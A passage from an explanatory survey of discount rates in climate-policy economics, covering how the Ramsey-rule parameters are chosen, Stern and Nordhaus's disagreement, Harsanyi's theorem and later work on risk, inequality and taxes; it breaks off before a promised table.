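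In 1928, Ramsey noticed a problem with a discount rate that falls over time. If people at that time discounted the next fifty years heavily and later years lightly, they would use the low rate to compare 2000 with 2050, but people alive in 2000 would use the high rate. Each generation would want to abandon the plan it inherited, even though they all discount the future in the same way.

Dasgupta replies that agent-relative ethics belongs to private life, and that public officials should be impartial. Ramsey may have made the same distinction. In a talk to a private society, he said of the world's eventual death that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate in the talk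 and a public one in his 1928 paper.

The reply is less convincing for governments than for individual officials, because governments routinely put their own citizens ahead of foreigners, and few people think this is always wrong. However, Beckerman and Hepburn concede that loyalty to one's own group has led to terrible treatment of outsiders, and that explaining how partiality evolved doesn't justify it. One such explanation is that people treat others decently partly because others can retaliate, and future generations can't. Beckerman and Hepburn claim that climate policy has to consider more than one ethical system, but they don't claim to know which is right.

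Even people who accept Stern's ethics can disagree about ρ, because it includes a forecast of extinction. Beckerman and Hepburn mention the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the odds that our civilisation survives this century at no better than even. Treating this as a risk of extinction would imply a ρ of about 0.7%, seven times Stern's figure.

*Ethics, equity and the economics of climate change*, a later paper by Stern, argues that different philosophical approaches generally support strong action on climate change. If so, a government could decide to act without settling ρ, but it would still need a value for ρ to decide how much to spend.

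Beckerman and Hepburn recommend surveys, experiments and studies of the values implicit in social institutions. They reject both market rates and rule by philosopher-kings, and cite Isaiah Berlin's warning that rulers have often caused misery by disregarding living people in pursuit of a distant goal.

### Ranking outcomes and recommending policies

A common objection is that ρ = 0 must be wrong because it would demand crushing sacrifices from people alive now. Kelleher and Wagner reply that ranking outcomes is different from recommending a policy. Other things being equal, an outcome in which five people live and one dies is better than one in which one lives and five die. But many people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person for their organs, even if that were the only way to save the five.

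An economist can use a zero rate of pure time preference (ρ = 0) to rank a future with very heavy saving above the alternatives and still deny that the present generation has to bring it about. Harsanyi added up wellbeing to compare outcomes but rejected the utilitarian claim that people must always produce the best one.

If this reply works, it also weakens Dasgupta's saving test, because a 97.5% saving rate is no evidence against η = 1 if nobody is recommending it. Dasgupta could restate the test as a comparison of outcomes. With η = 1 and ρ = 0.1%, a future in which consumption starts at 2.5 and reaches 124 after a century ranks above one in which it starts at 51 and reaches 360, because its people are richer in the very distant future. Many of us would deny that the first future is better, even if it came about by luck, without anyone's sacrifice. This version of the test still counts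 against η = 1, but it can't show that a sacrifice is too much to ask.

An analyst who has to recommend something also needs a view about that. Suppose the analyst decides that no generation has to save more than 30% of its output. Every value of η in the table calls for more than 30%, so the analyst will recommend 30% whichever of those values the argument about η supports. The limit is also a value judgment, and the Ramsey rule doesn't help to set it.

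Kelleher and Wagner want economists to present their rankings as one input among several, but find that economists rarely stop there. The Stern review acknowledges that its framework leaves out the ethics of how outcomes come about, then concludes that strong action is "clearly warranted". Nordhaus points out that other ethical views would lead to very different policies, then describes a policy that allows 3.4°C of warming by 2200 as optimal. An analyst could avoid this by giving elected politicians the ranking and letting them decide how much sacrifice is too much. Politicians have a better democratic claim to make that decision than an economist does, but they would have to make what may be the most important value judgment with no help from the model.

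## The case for matching the method to the parameter

The Stern review mixed the two methods, and Dasgupta called the mixture "neither good economics nor good philosophy". He objected that the selection was arbitrary, because Stern relied on consumers for η but ignored them for ρ. He also objected that the resulting pair of values fails a moral test, since it implies a 97% saving rate.

Either charge could be true without the other. If an analyst has a good reason for treating ρ and η differently, the choice of methods isn't arbitrary, even if the resulting values are terrible. An analyst who chose each method by coin toss might still end up with values that nobody objects to.

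Arbitrary selection matters because it gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Suppose behaviour suggests ρ = 2% and η = 2, moral argument supports ρ = 0.1% and η = 3, and consumption will grow by 1.3% a year.

| Source of ρ | Source of η | r | Value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Behaviour | 4.6% | $11 |
| Moral argument | Moral argument | 4.0% | $20 |
| Moral argument | Behaviour | 2.7% | $70 |
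| Behaviour | Moral argument | 5.9% | $3 |

The analyses that use a single method give fairly similar results, while the results of those that mix methods differ by a factor of more than 20. An analyst who can pick a method for each parameter can reach a more extreme answer, in either direction, than behaviour alone or moral argument alone would support. The economist Charles Manski warns that economists sometimes deliberately specify welfare functions that justify the policies they favour. Anyone who mixes methods needs a rule, set in advance, for which method each parameter gets, and a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on the results.

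### Splitting η in two

Kaplow and Weisbach (2011), in *Discount rates, social judgments, individuals' risk preferences, and uncertainty*, derive a rule for matching the method to the parameter from what the parameters mean. The standard models use a single parameter, η, both for how much wellbeing a person gets from extra consumption and for how much society should value that wellbeing. The first is a fact about the person, which economists usually estimate from choices under risk, while the second is an ethical question.

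To separate them, let α be an individual's risk aversion over consumption (the γ of one person), and let β be society's aversion to inequality in wellbeing. A person who consumes c then has wellbeing

U = c^(1 − α)/(1 − α),

and society values that wellbeing at

U^(1 − β)/(1 − β).

Putting the first expression into the second gives a multiple of c^((1 − α)(1 − β)). In the standard models the corresponding power of c is 1 − η, so

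η = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β).

With α = β = 0.5, η is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than the sum of α and β, 1. Suppose one person consumes 16 times as much as another. An extra dollar brings the richer person a quarter as much wellbeing, because 16^(−0.5) = 1/4. The richer person also has four times as much wellbeing, so society counts each extra unit of it half as much (4^(−0.5) = 1/2). The extra dollar therefore counts an eighth as much, which is 16^(−0.75). η is less than the sum because β applies to the inequality in wellbeing, which is smaller than the inequality in consumption that α applies to.

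More generally, η = α + εβ, where ε is the percentage by which wellbeing rises when consumption rises by 1%. In the example, ε is 0.5. Kaplow and Weisbach think it can be quite low in wealthy societies. If 1% more consumption raised wellbeing by only 0.1%, even a β of 1 would add just 0.1 to η, and nearly all of η would be a matter of fact. They therefore want the choice of a discount rate to depend more on evidence about risk preferences and less on ethical reflection.

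The formula with constant α and β works as expected only when α is below 1 and β is not negative. At α = 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption and η becomes 1 + β/ln c, which changes with the level of consumption and even with whether the analyst measures it in dollars or thousands of dollars. Above 1, U is negative and a positive β lowers η. For example, α = 2 and β = 0.5 give η = 1.5, so an analyst who adds a concern for equality of wellbeing discounts the consumption of richer descendants less. Kaplow and Weisbach point out that negative values of β restore the usual relationship (β = −0.5 gives η = 2.5). But they also consider α > 1 the plausible case, so the problem arises for realistic values. The general version avoids it if wellbeing is positive, but then the analyst has to decide what counts as zero wellbeing and can't infer that from choices under risk.

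### What a single η hides

An analyst who argues directly for a value of η may have to change β when the estimate of α changes. Suppose the analyst settles on η = 0.75 for ethical reasons while the best estimate of α is 0.5. This implies β = 0.5, a moderate preference for helping people with less wellbeing. If a better study of insurance choices then puts α at 0.8, keeping η at 0.75 requires β = −0.25, which gives extra weight to people who already have more wellbeing. It would be strange to change one's ethics in this way because of a finding about insurance. Kaplow and Weisbach conclude that the analyst should fix β, let α follow the evidence and accept whatever η results.

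The shortcut causes more trouble if α differs between generations. With β = 0.5, the standard formula gives a generation with α = 0.75 about 41% more weight than a generation with α = 0.5 and the same wellbeing. Kaplow and Weisbach compare this to weighting people by whether they prefer chocolate or vanilla. The formula can even rank a policy above an alternative that would give every generation more wellbeing.

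The same division applies to ρ. Kaplow, Moyer and Weisbach (2011), in *The Social Evaluation of Intergenerational Policies*, distinguish discounting by individuals from discounting by an outside evaluator, and in each case separate pure time preference from the effect of having more. This gives four parameters:

| | Because it comes later | Because there is already more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals (a matter of fact) | Impatience about one's own life | α |
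| Evaluator (an ethical matter) | ρ | β |

A climate model needs all four, because analysts use it both to predict how much people will save and to judge the result. If people discount their own future wellbeing at 2% a year, the analyst should put 2% into the part of the model that predicts saving, and can still use 0.1% to compare the wellbeing of different generations. Kaplow and colleagues find that past work often confuses these parameters.

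Kaplow and Weisbach can therefore answer Dasgupta's charge of arbitrariness. If society should simply add up wellbeing, β is 0 and η equals α, so it is right to take η from consumers and ρ from moral philosophers.

But this is a better defence of the mixture than Stern gave. The Stern review called η "essentially a value judgment", and in a 2008 lecture Stern said that behaviour under risk offers very little guidance, so economists have to address the ethics directly. Dasgupta criticises Stern for relying on behaviour to set η, while Kaplow and Weisbach criticise him for not relying on it enough. If the estimate of 2 to 4 that Dasgupta cites from American consumers is right, a utilitarian who follows Kaplow and Weisbach's rule should use a much higher η than Stern's value of 1.

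Kaplow and Weisbach also reject the moral test behind Dasgupta's second charge. They think it gets the order backwards by deriving principles from conclusions about saving. They add that people who reject a very high saving rate may not care much about future generations, in which case their objection is no reason to raise η.

Their complaint about the order seems too strong, because people often give up a moral principle after seeing what it implies. But their division of η into α and β does limit what the test can change. If α is a fact about people, a shocking saving rate can be evidence about β but not about α. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1%, raising β to 3 gives η = 2 and lowers the best saving rate to 49%. An analyst who has taken α from behaviour can still revise β in response to the test, which isn't possible if all of η comes from data.

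### Whether gambles reveal wellbeing

Kaplow and Weisbach's argument works only if α can be measured from choices under risk. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that such choices can't show how quickly extra income loses its value to a person.

Suppose Anna is indifferent between a certain $40,000 a year and an even chance of $10,000 or $90,000. This fits α = 0.5, since the square root of 40,000 is 200, the average of the square roots of 10,000 and 90,000 (100 and 300). On the usual interpretation, Anna's wellbeing rises with the square root of her consumption, so going from $10,000 to $40,000 does her as much good as going from $40,000 to $90,000. But perhaps her wellbeing rises in proportion to her consumption and she dislikes taking chances with her wellbeing. Then the move from $40,000 to $90,000 does her more good,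 and an extra dollar is worth as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor.

If Anna always ranks gambles by the average square root of consumption, both interpretations fit every choice she makes between them. But in the formula, α should be 0.5 if the square-root interpretation is right and 0 if the proportional one is. With β = 0.5, η is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Hammitt makes the same argument about saving. A person who spreads consumption evenly over time may do so because each extra dollar benefits them less, or just because they like a smooth path.

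A well-known way to close this gap is to assume that people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself. Hammitt reports that the legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher John Broome make this assumption. If it holds, Anna's reluctance to gamble must come entirely from the shape of her wellbeing, and α is 0.5. The assumption may be reasonable, but it is a claim about what wellbeing is or how to measure it, and Anna's choices don't support it over the alternative.

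Other ways of measuring the value of extra income also need assumptions. An analyst can use people's ratings of their own happiness, but must assume that each step on the scale represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. Or the analyst can assume that a small cut in the risk of death does everyone equal good, and infer that someone who will pay twice as much for it gets half as much from each dollar. Income tax rates are evidence about η only if governments choose them to maximise social welfare. Even then, the rates would reflect α and β together, so an analyst couldn't use them to work out how much of η is a fact about taxpayers and how much is the government's concern for equality.

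Kaplow and Weisbach acknowledge that estimates of risk aversion vary widely, but say the variation doesn't entitle analysts to substitute their own values. That is a good reply when reliable studies are scarce, but it doesn't answer Hammitt, whose problem would remain even if economists had observed every choice anyone ever made. Hammitt concludes that someone has to choose the weights by judgment.

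An analyst could estimate the value of extra income without making a moral judgment, much as a doctor estimates a patient's pain, which is a matter of fact that the patient's behaviour only partly reveals. But some of the disagreement is philosophical. Hammitt distinguishes accounts on which wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, having good experiences, or having things that are good whether or not one wants them. What an extra dollar does for Anna may depend on which account is right, and more data about Anna won't settle that. So although α and β concern separate questions, observed choices may not be able to answer the one about α.

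### Risks to a whole society

Even a perfectly measured α may not be enough for a decision that affects everyone. Suppose one policy is certain to kill 10,000 randomly chosen people out of a million, and another has a 1% chance of killing the whole million. Each person faces a 1% risk of death either way. People who care only about their own survival will be indifferent, however cautious they are, so their attitudes to risk can't explain why a society might prefer one policy.

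Kelleher and Wagner note that the standard formula ties together an individual's aversion to risk, the same individual's aversion to ups and downs over time, society's aversion to risk and society's aversion to inequality. They describe a welfare function that can treat these separately:

V = Σ π × H(Σ G(U))

U is a person's lifetime wellbeing in one possible outcome, and G gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. The inner sum covers everyone alive in that outcome. H represents society's attitude to risk, and the outer sum weights each outcome by its probability π. If H is a straight line, the two policies in the example are equally good, but if each further addition to the total counts for less, the certain loss of 10,000 people is better than the 1% chance of losing everyone.

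Risk aversion is therefore both a fact about a person and a judgment about a society, and an analyst needs a separate number for each. The analyst can estimate the shape of U from evidence about individuals. The analyst can't infer H from the gambles people take with their own lives, but could ask people what they think about shared risks. Some economists would deny that H should be curved at all, since Harsanyi's theorem rules out a curved H for anyone who accepts its conditions.

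### Risks taken on behalf of others

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak combines observed attitudes with a moral principle in a different way. She proposes that someone who decides for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk if it is known. Otherwise, the decision-maker should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude.

Buchak's theory of risk allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes beyond their probability. Take a gamble with a chance p of a good outcome, worth B, and otherwise a bad one, worth A. The gamble is worth

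A + r(p) × (B − A),

where r(p) is the weight the person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst case (and has nothing to do with the discount rate). Someone who goes by average wellbeing has r(p) = p. A more cautious person might have r(p) = p².

Suppose a treatment has a 99% chance of giving a patient 100 units of wellbeing and a 1% chance of giving none, while a safer treatment gives 98.5 units for certain. A patient with r(p) = p values the risky treatment at 99 and should get it. For a patient with r(p) = p², it is worth only 98.01, so the safer treatment is better. If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, a doctor who doesn't know the patient's attitude should choose the safer treatment.

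In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak applies the principle to future people, whose attitudes nobody can observe. The resulting climate policy gives extra weight to the worse possible consequences but still gives some weight to the better ones.

This is mixed elicitation within a single parameter. The rule specifies when to use behaviour and when to use the moral principle, so an analyst can't switch between them to get a preferred result. But much depends on which attitudes count as reasonable, and observing how cautious people are doesn't settle that. If the safer treatment gave 97.5 units, a doctor who set the limit at r(p) = p² would choose the risky one, but a doctor who set it at r(p) = p³ would choose the safer one, because the gamble would then be worth only 97.03 units.

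The rule is also easier to apply to one patient than to a population. If a policy exposes everyone affected to the same gamble, and half of them are known to be cautious and half are not, the government can't follow everyone's attitude to risk. It needs a further principle to decide whose attitude should prevail.

### Two discount rates for two questions

Analysts can mix methods across separate calculations as well as within a single welfare calculation. In *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* (2012), the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams argue that analysts need two discount rates because they ask two different questions. One rate is used to test whether a policy raises social welfare, and ethical argument can help set it. The other measures opportunity cost and is used to test whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those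 who lose and still be better off (a potential Pareto improvement). Market returns set this second rate because the compensation would have to come through financial markets.

The two rates can lead to opposite conclusions. The project that spends $1,000 today to prevent $20,000 of damage in 100 years raises welfare at Stern's rate of 1.4%. It fails the compensation test at a market return of 4.3%, because descendants who inherited the $1,000 as a debt would owe more than the project saves them. These results are consistent, because a transfer from one generation to another can do more good than harm even if the recipients could never pay it back.

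Kelleher thinks this may explain part of the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern. Nordhaus described a plan in which the present generation cuts emissions, borrows enough to keep its consumption unchanged, and passes on the debt. He argued that, with market returns as the discount rate, generations born more than fifty years later would still gain, because the avoided damage would more than cover the debt. Someone looking for plans like this has a good reason to use a market rate, even if they don't believe it reflects how much future people matter.

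Kelleher, however, doubts that the compensation test is worth much, because it doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. Adding up what people would pay also doesn't reliably show that compensation is possible, and sometimes both a change and its reversal pass the test. These objections are much weaker if the government actually borrows and compensates people, as in Nordhaus's plan, but few analyses make their conclusions depend on this being done.

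Stern and Dasgupta may be asking different questions too. Kelleher reads Stern as ranking outcomes by how much good they contain, and Dasgupta as ranking them by everything that matters ethically, including what one generation may ask of another. If Kelleher is right, they can use different discount rates without disagreeing.

An analyst who accepts Goulder and Williams's distinction should report the two results separately. Averaging 1.4% and 4.3% would give a rate of 2.85%, at which the project is worth about $1,200 and just passes. But the analyst couldn't tell from this result whether the project raises welfare or whether future people could pay for it.

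### Who decides what counts as a fact

All these proposals require someone to separate the factual questions from the ethical ones, and the symbols in the Ramsey rule are a poor guide to which is which. For example, the 0.1% in Stern's ρ is a forecast. How much of η is factual depends on β. Setting β to 0 makes η entirely empirical, but choosing 0 is an ethical position, so an economist who describes η as an empirical parameter has already accepted utilitarianism, perhaps without noticing.

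Calling a question ethical also doesn't settle how to answer it. Kaplow and Weisbach leave β and ρ to an outside evaluator, who seems similar to the social planner Nordhaus objected to. A descriptivist could accept their whole division and still want the public's answers to the ethical questions, from surveys, votes or the policies of elected governments. Matching the method to the parameter rules out inferring β from people's private gambles, but it leaves open the choice between moral argument and public opinion.

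A stated rule removes some of the arbitrariness. It stops an analyst from switching between rows of the first table after seeing the results, and it lets critics check whether the analyst has treated similar parameters alike. But "always use behaviour" is also a stated rule, and a stated rule can still be arbitrary. A rule answers Dasgupta's first charge only if there is a good reason for it. Kaplow and Weisbach have one, because behaviour can be evidence of what people get from consumption without being evidence of what generations owe each other. That reason is equally good whether it leads to a high or a low discount rate.

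That reason doesn't show whether the numbers will work well together. Under the rule, the evidence on α, the argument about β and the argument about ρ can come from three groups of experts who never consult one another. Even if each group does its job perfectly, the model might still produce a recommended saving rate that all three would reject.

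## Whether the parameters can be chosen separately

Having three groups of experts each set one parameter makes sense only if an analyst can change one parameter without changing what the others mean, which depends on the model. In the standard model, a single number sets several parameters, so the experts would have to agree on it. Other models have a separate number for each parameter, but some combinations of values lead to choices that almost nobody would defend.

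### One η for three jobs

The standard model, discounted expected utility, ranks policies by

W = Σ π × Σ U(C)/(1 + ρ)^t, where U(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or the logarithm of C if η = 1.

The outer sum covers the possible outcomes, each with its probability π, and the inner sum covers every person in every year t. Apart from π and ρ, the weight on an extra dollar depends only on how much the recipient already consumes, whether the recipient is a richer neighbour, the same person in a more prosperous year, or the same person in the same year if the economy turns out well. So η measures aversion to inequality, to variation in consumption over time and to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, point out that economists have interpreted η in all three ways, and that the standard model can't distinguish them.

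An analyst who looks for evidence on each job separately will probably find three different values of η. Suppose insurance choices suggest η = 3, income taxes suggest 1.5, and how people spread their spending over their lives suggests 0.5. With ρ = 0.1% and growth of 1.3%, a $1,000 loss in 100 years is then worth $20, $131 or $474 today, respectively.

The analyst can't use a different η for each job, because the model has only one U. The economist Richard Tol noticed that the Stern review discounts with η = 1 but takes its estimates of the cost of a climate disaster from work by Nordhaus and Boyer that used η = 4. At η = 4, people would give up 2.2% of their consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing half of it, but at η = 1 they would give up only 0.7%. Both choices favour strong action, because the higher value makes disasters look worse and the lower one makes the future count for more.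 Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, agrees that Stern should address the inconsistency but thinks it began with Nordhaus and Boyer.

Quiggin nevertheless defends having a single η. One advantage is that people can test their intuitions about the distant future on a more familiar case, redistribution between rich and poor people today. When Quiggin wrote, average world income was about $7,000 a person, and the Stern review's projections implied about $100,000 in 2100. At η = 1, giving up $70 now is worthwhile if people in 2100 gain at least $1,000. The same η also justifies taking $1,000 from someone with $100,000 a year even if only $70 of it reaches someone with $7,000 and the rest is lost to administration and weaker incentives.

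At η = 2, the $70 sacrifice would have to bring people in 2100 about $14,300 to be worthwhile, which may seem a reasonable limit on what we owe to much richer descendants. But redistribution would then be worthwhile even if only $4.90 of each $1,000 reached the poorer person. Many people who like η = 2 in one case will dislike it in the other, and using one η for both makes that conflict visible.

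Quiggin also argues that people who follow expected utility don't abandon their own plans. If they decide today what to do in each contingency, they will still want to do it when that contingency arises. Quiggin claims that other models of choice have this property only under special conditions.

Quiggin concedes that no single pair of ρ and η matches what people choose over time, what they choose under risk and what they think about redistribution. Critics can therefore find an absurd implication of any values they dislike, and Quiggin doesn't consider this a useful way to argue. That objection would apply to Dasgupta's saving test of Stern's values, but also to similar tests of Nordhaus's values.

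### Separating risk from time

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a formula around 1990 that has one parameter for risk and another for time. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

U_t = [C_t^(1 − η) + μ_t^(1 − η)/(1 + ρ)]^(1/(1 − η))

μ_t = (the average of U_(t+1)^(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − γ))

Here U_t is the value of everything from year t onwards. The lower line replaces the gamble over next year's U with μ, the certain value that would be equally good, and only γ affects this step. The upper line then combines μ with this year's consumption, and ρ and η determine how willing the person is to have less in one year and more in another. Setting γ equal to η gives the standard model.

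Descriptivists like this formula because it fits financial markets better. Kelleher and Wagner point out that a prescriptivist could also want to separate risk from time. Broome, for example, finds it reasonable to value each possible outcome on its own, but less reasonable to value each year of a life on its own, since a life might go better if it avoids large swings or steadily improves.

The formula also meets Quiggin's demand that people stick to their plans. The future affects U_t only through U_(t+1), the measure the person will use next year, so they will have no reason to overturn today's plan then. Meeting the demand therefore doesn't require a single η.

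Fleurbaey and Zuber object instead that Epstein-Zin preferences can favour an option that turns out worse whatever happens. As a simple example, suppose someone lives for two years, with ρ = 0, η = 0 and γ = 2. Because ρ and η are zero, they care only about total consumption, not its timing. Option A gives them 50 this year and then either 50 or 10 next year, with equal chances. Option B gives them 10 this year and then either 89 or 49. Their total is 100 or 60 under A and 99 or 59 under B, so A leaves them better off either way. But the formula gives A a value of 50 + 16.7 = 66.7 and B a value of 10 + 63.2 = 73.2. B's value is higher because the formula applies γ only to next year's gamble, which is much smaller relative to next year's consumption under B.

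Kelleher and Wagner object mainly that the formula treats society as one person who lives through all the years. It cannot account for the number of people alive, or for a policy that helps some people and harms others. If an analyst applies it to a whole society, γ has to represent both individuals' and society's aversion to risk, and η has to represent both aversion to ups and downs within a life and aversion to inequality between generations. Someone might not mind a poor year followed by a rich one in their own life and still object to a poor generation followed by a rich one. They accept that the formula may help to predict behaviour, but think the welfare function with separate G and H is better for evaluating policies.

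### Harsanyi's theorem

Separate functions for inequality and social risk seem to let a planner choose each attitude freely. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, shows that this freedom has a price. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. Society ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. Society follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

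If all three hold, social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A person's utility here is a scale that represents their choices between gambles, where a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes.

The proof is easy to follow for two people, Carla and Ben. Suppose there is a worst outcome, which gives both of them a utility of 0 and has a social value of 0. A second outcome gives Carla 1 and Ben 0, and has social value a. A third gives Carla 0 and Ben 1, and has social value b. Now take any policy that gives Carla an expected utility of 0.3 and Ben 0.5, and compare it with a lottery that has a 30% chance of Carla's good outcome, a 50% chance of Ben's and a 20% chance of the worst.

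The lottery also gives Carla an expected utility of 0.3 and Ben 0.5, so both are indifferent between it and the policy. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent too. Since society uses expected utility, the lottery's social value is 0.3a + 0.5b, and the policy must have the same value. Similar reasoning works for other numbers, so

W = a × (Carla's utility) + b × (Ben's utility).

The theorem doesn't fix a and b, so a planner still has to decide how to weigh Carla against Ben. But W is linear in each person's utility, so the planner can't have an attitude to risk that differs from everyone else's.

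Suppose everyone has γ = 2 over consumption, and a policy offers an even chance of everyone getting $50,000 a year or everyone getting $100,000. Each person values this gamble as much as a guaranteed $66,667. A planner who has taken γ = 5 from a moral principle values it at about $58,600 and would rather give everyone a guaranteed $60,000, although everyone prefers the gamble. A planner with γ = 0 values it at $75,000 and would choose it over a guaranteed $70,000, although everyone prefers the $70,000. Whenever the planner's γ differs from 2, the planner will overrule the whole population in some choices.

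Similarly, in the AI deployment example, a planner who adds up years of life would launch at a 50% risk of failure, even if everyone alive valued a lifespan by its square root and therefore wanted to wait.

### Which condition to give up

The conflict also arises for inequality aversion. A coin toss will decide which of Carla and Ben gets 9 units of utility and which gets 1. The alternative is 4.5 units each for certain. Both prefer the coin toss, because each expects 5 units from it. A planner wants to give priority to the worse off, so she adds up the square roots of their utilities, as a positive β does in Kaplow and Weisbach's formula. She can evaluate the coin toss in two ways.

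- Judge the final outcomes. Whoever wins, the sum is √9 + √1 = 4. The certain option gives 2 × √4.5 = 4.24, so the planner chooses it and overrules both Carla and Ben. This gives up the Pareto principle for gambles.
- Judge each person's expectations. The coin toss gives 2 × √5 = 4.47, so the planner chooses it. But once the coin has landed the outcome is worth only 4, and the planner will wish they had chosen the certain option. They know this before the toss. This gives up expected utility for society.

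Kelleher and Wagner describe both problems without saying which is worse. Giving up the Pareto principle seems easier to defend here, because Carla and Ben agree only while neither knows who will lose. But this defence doesn't help the planner with γ = 5. In that example, everyone ends up with the same amount in either outcome, so there is no loser to protect.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a criterion that reflects this difference. For each outcome, they find the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that outcome. With the square-root rule, that level is 4 when one person has 9 and the other has 1. They then rank policies by the expected value of this level. If everyone always has the same utility as everyone else, the level equals that shared utility, and society takes exactly the risks people want to take. The criterion departs from people's risk preferences only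 when some will end up worse off than others.

Oddly, though, the evaluation of a risky policy under criteria of this kind can depend on the past welfare of people who are now dead, as Kelleher and Wagner note. For example, how much climate risk to take could depend on living standards in ancient Egypt.

A planner can also reject the theorem's assumptions about individuals. Many people don't follow expected utility theory, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Or the planner can say that the Pareto principle should concern what is good for people rather than what they prefer. The planner with γ = 5 could then argue that everyone underestimates how bad it would be to end up with $50,000. That might be true, but it is the sort of argument that led Nordhaus to complain about Government House utilitarianism.

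### The young and the old

Time preference raises a similar problem. Kaplow and colleagues let an analyst use one rate for people's impatience about their own lives and a lower one for comparing generations. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden 2023) shows that this commits the analyst to a view about people of different ages who are alive at the same time.

Suppose a planner thinks that $1 for an 80-year-old today does as much good as $M for a 20-year-old today. The 20-year-old would be equally happy with $1 now or $R at the age of 80. If the planner respects that preference, $M for the 20-year-old today is as good as $MR for the same person in 60 years. But the planner also has a discount rate r for consumption, at which $1 for an 80-year-old today is as good as $(1 + r)^60 for an 80-year-old in 60 years. Putting these together gives

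(1 + r)^60 = M × R.

People who can save and borrow at a market return i will do so until R equals (1 + i)^60, so

M = ((1 + r)/(1 + i))^60.

Eden takes r = 1.5% from Stern and i = 6% from Nordhaus, which makes M about 0.074. A planner who uses both rates must believe that $7.50 does more good for a 20-year-old than $100 does for an 80-year-old. (Eden gives $6, using an approximation.) If people can't borrow as much as they would like, R is higher and M is lower.

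The size of the effect depends heavily on the market return. At 2%, which is closer to the bond yields the EPA uses, the planner would value $74 for the 20-year-old as much as $100 for the 80-year-old. A gap of half a percentage point is much easier to accept than one of 4.5 points.

Eden also works out how a planner would divide consumption between age groups if they could redistribute it freely. Under the standard model, the best ratio of an 80-year-old's consumption to a 20-year-old's is

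((1 + planner's ρ)/(1 + individuals' ρ))^(60/η).

If individuals discount their own future wellbeing at 4%, the planner discounts it at zero, and η = 1, then an 80-year-old should consume about a tenth as much as a 20-year-old. If the rates are instead 2% for individuals and 0.1% for the planner, the 80-year-old should consume 32% as much, or 57% as much if η = 2.

This happens because impatient people prefer to consume more when young and less when old. Moving consumption towards the young makes every future person's lifetime better by their own standards. Only people who are already old when the policy starts lose, and a planner who counts all generations equally will accept their loss.

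In *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) conclude that market rates matter much less for investments with very distant benefits. Eden disagrees, finding a link at every horizon. In Eden's example with a 120-year horizon, the planner could treat 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds equally today, but 60 years from now would have to value 55 cents for a 20-year-old as much as $100 for an 80-year-old.

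Eden sees four ways to respond. The planner can accept favouring the young, discount future generations more, overrule people's preferences about when in their lives to consume, or use different objectives for different decisions. The last option gives up on a single social welfare function. Overruling people is less drastic than it sounds, since governments already subsidise retirement saving, and Quiggin observes that people generally regret decisions made out of impatience. But a planner who overrules them can no longer claim to respect individuals' preferences about their own lives, which was part of the appeal of separate rates.

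### Taxes on saving and work

A low ρ also affects tax policy. Barrage (2018), in *Be careful what you calibrate for*, studies a government that discounts future wellbeing less than households do. Households save until the return no longer makes up for their own impatience, which is too little by the government's lower discount rate. The government should therefore subsidise saving, if it can, as well as tax carbon.

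With Stern's ρ of 0.1% for the government and about 1.5% for households, the subsidy has to make up a gap of 1.4% a year, which compounds to about 15% over a decade. In a draft of the paper, Barrage (2016) also calculates the best policies for a government that has to raise money by taxing wages or capital:

| | Government uses households' ρ | Government uses ρ = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital income | No tax after the first period | Subsidy of 30%, rising to 65% by 2100 |
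| Wages | Constant tax of 41% | Tax of 53%, falling to 36% by 2100 |
| Peak warming | About 3°C | Just under 2°C |

Many countries tax capital income heavily, so the policy in the right-hand column would be a radical change. If the government can't subsidise saving, the best carbon tax is 5% to 50% lower than if it could. This is because a carbon tax makes energy more expensive, which lowers the return on capital and discourages saving, so future generations inherit a better climate but less capital.

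Even someone sure about ρ = 0.1% needs to know η before deciding whether the carbon tax or the subsidies matter more. Barrage finds that at η = 1, setting the right carbon tax without any subsidy is worth a permanent 1.74% increase in consumption, while the right subsidies without a higher carbon tax are worth 0.27%. At η = 1.5, the carbon tax is worth 0.17% and the subsidies 0.44%. Barrage warns that these calculations leave out some severe climate risks and may overstate how well capital can replace what climate change destroys. Correcting for either would favour the carbon tax.

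None of this shows that ρ = 0.1% is wrong. But ρ concerns how much future people matter, whatever a policy does for them, so a government that uses 0.1% for climate policy and households' rate for everything else needs a reason for the difference.

### Combining people who discount differently

Even if a descriptivist takes every value from the public, so that the planner has no separate views, conflicts can remain because households differ from one another. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective dynamic choice*, consider people who discount at different rates and have to choose a shared stream of consumption. They prove that every method of combining these people's preferences is time-inconsistent if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one person dictate the result.

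In this example, one person has Stern's ρ of 0.1%, another has Nordhaus's 3%, and both get equal weight. They can have either 10 units of wellbeing in year 100 or 13 units in year 150. The two people can stand for two families with the same values in each generation. The table shows the average of their valuations.

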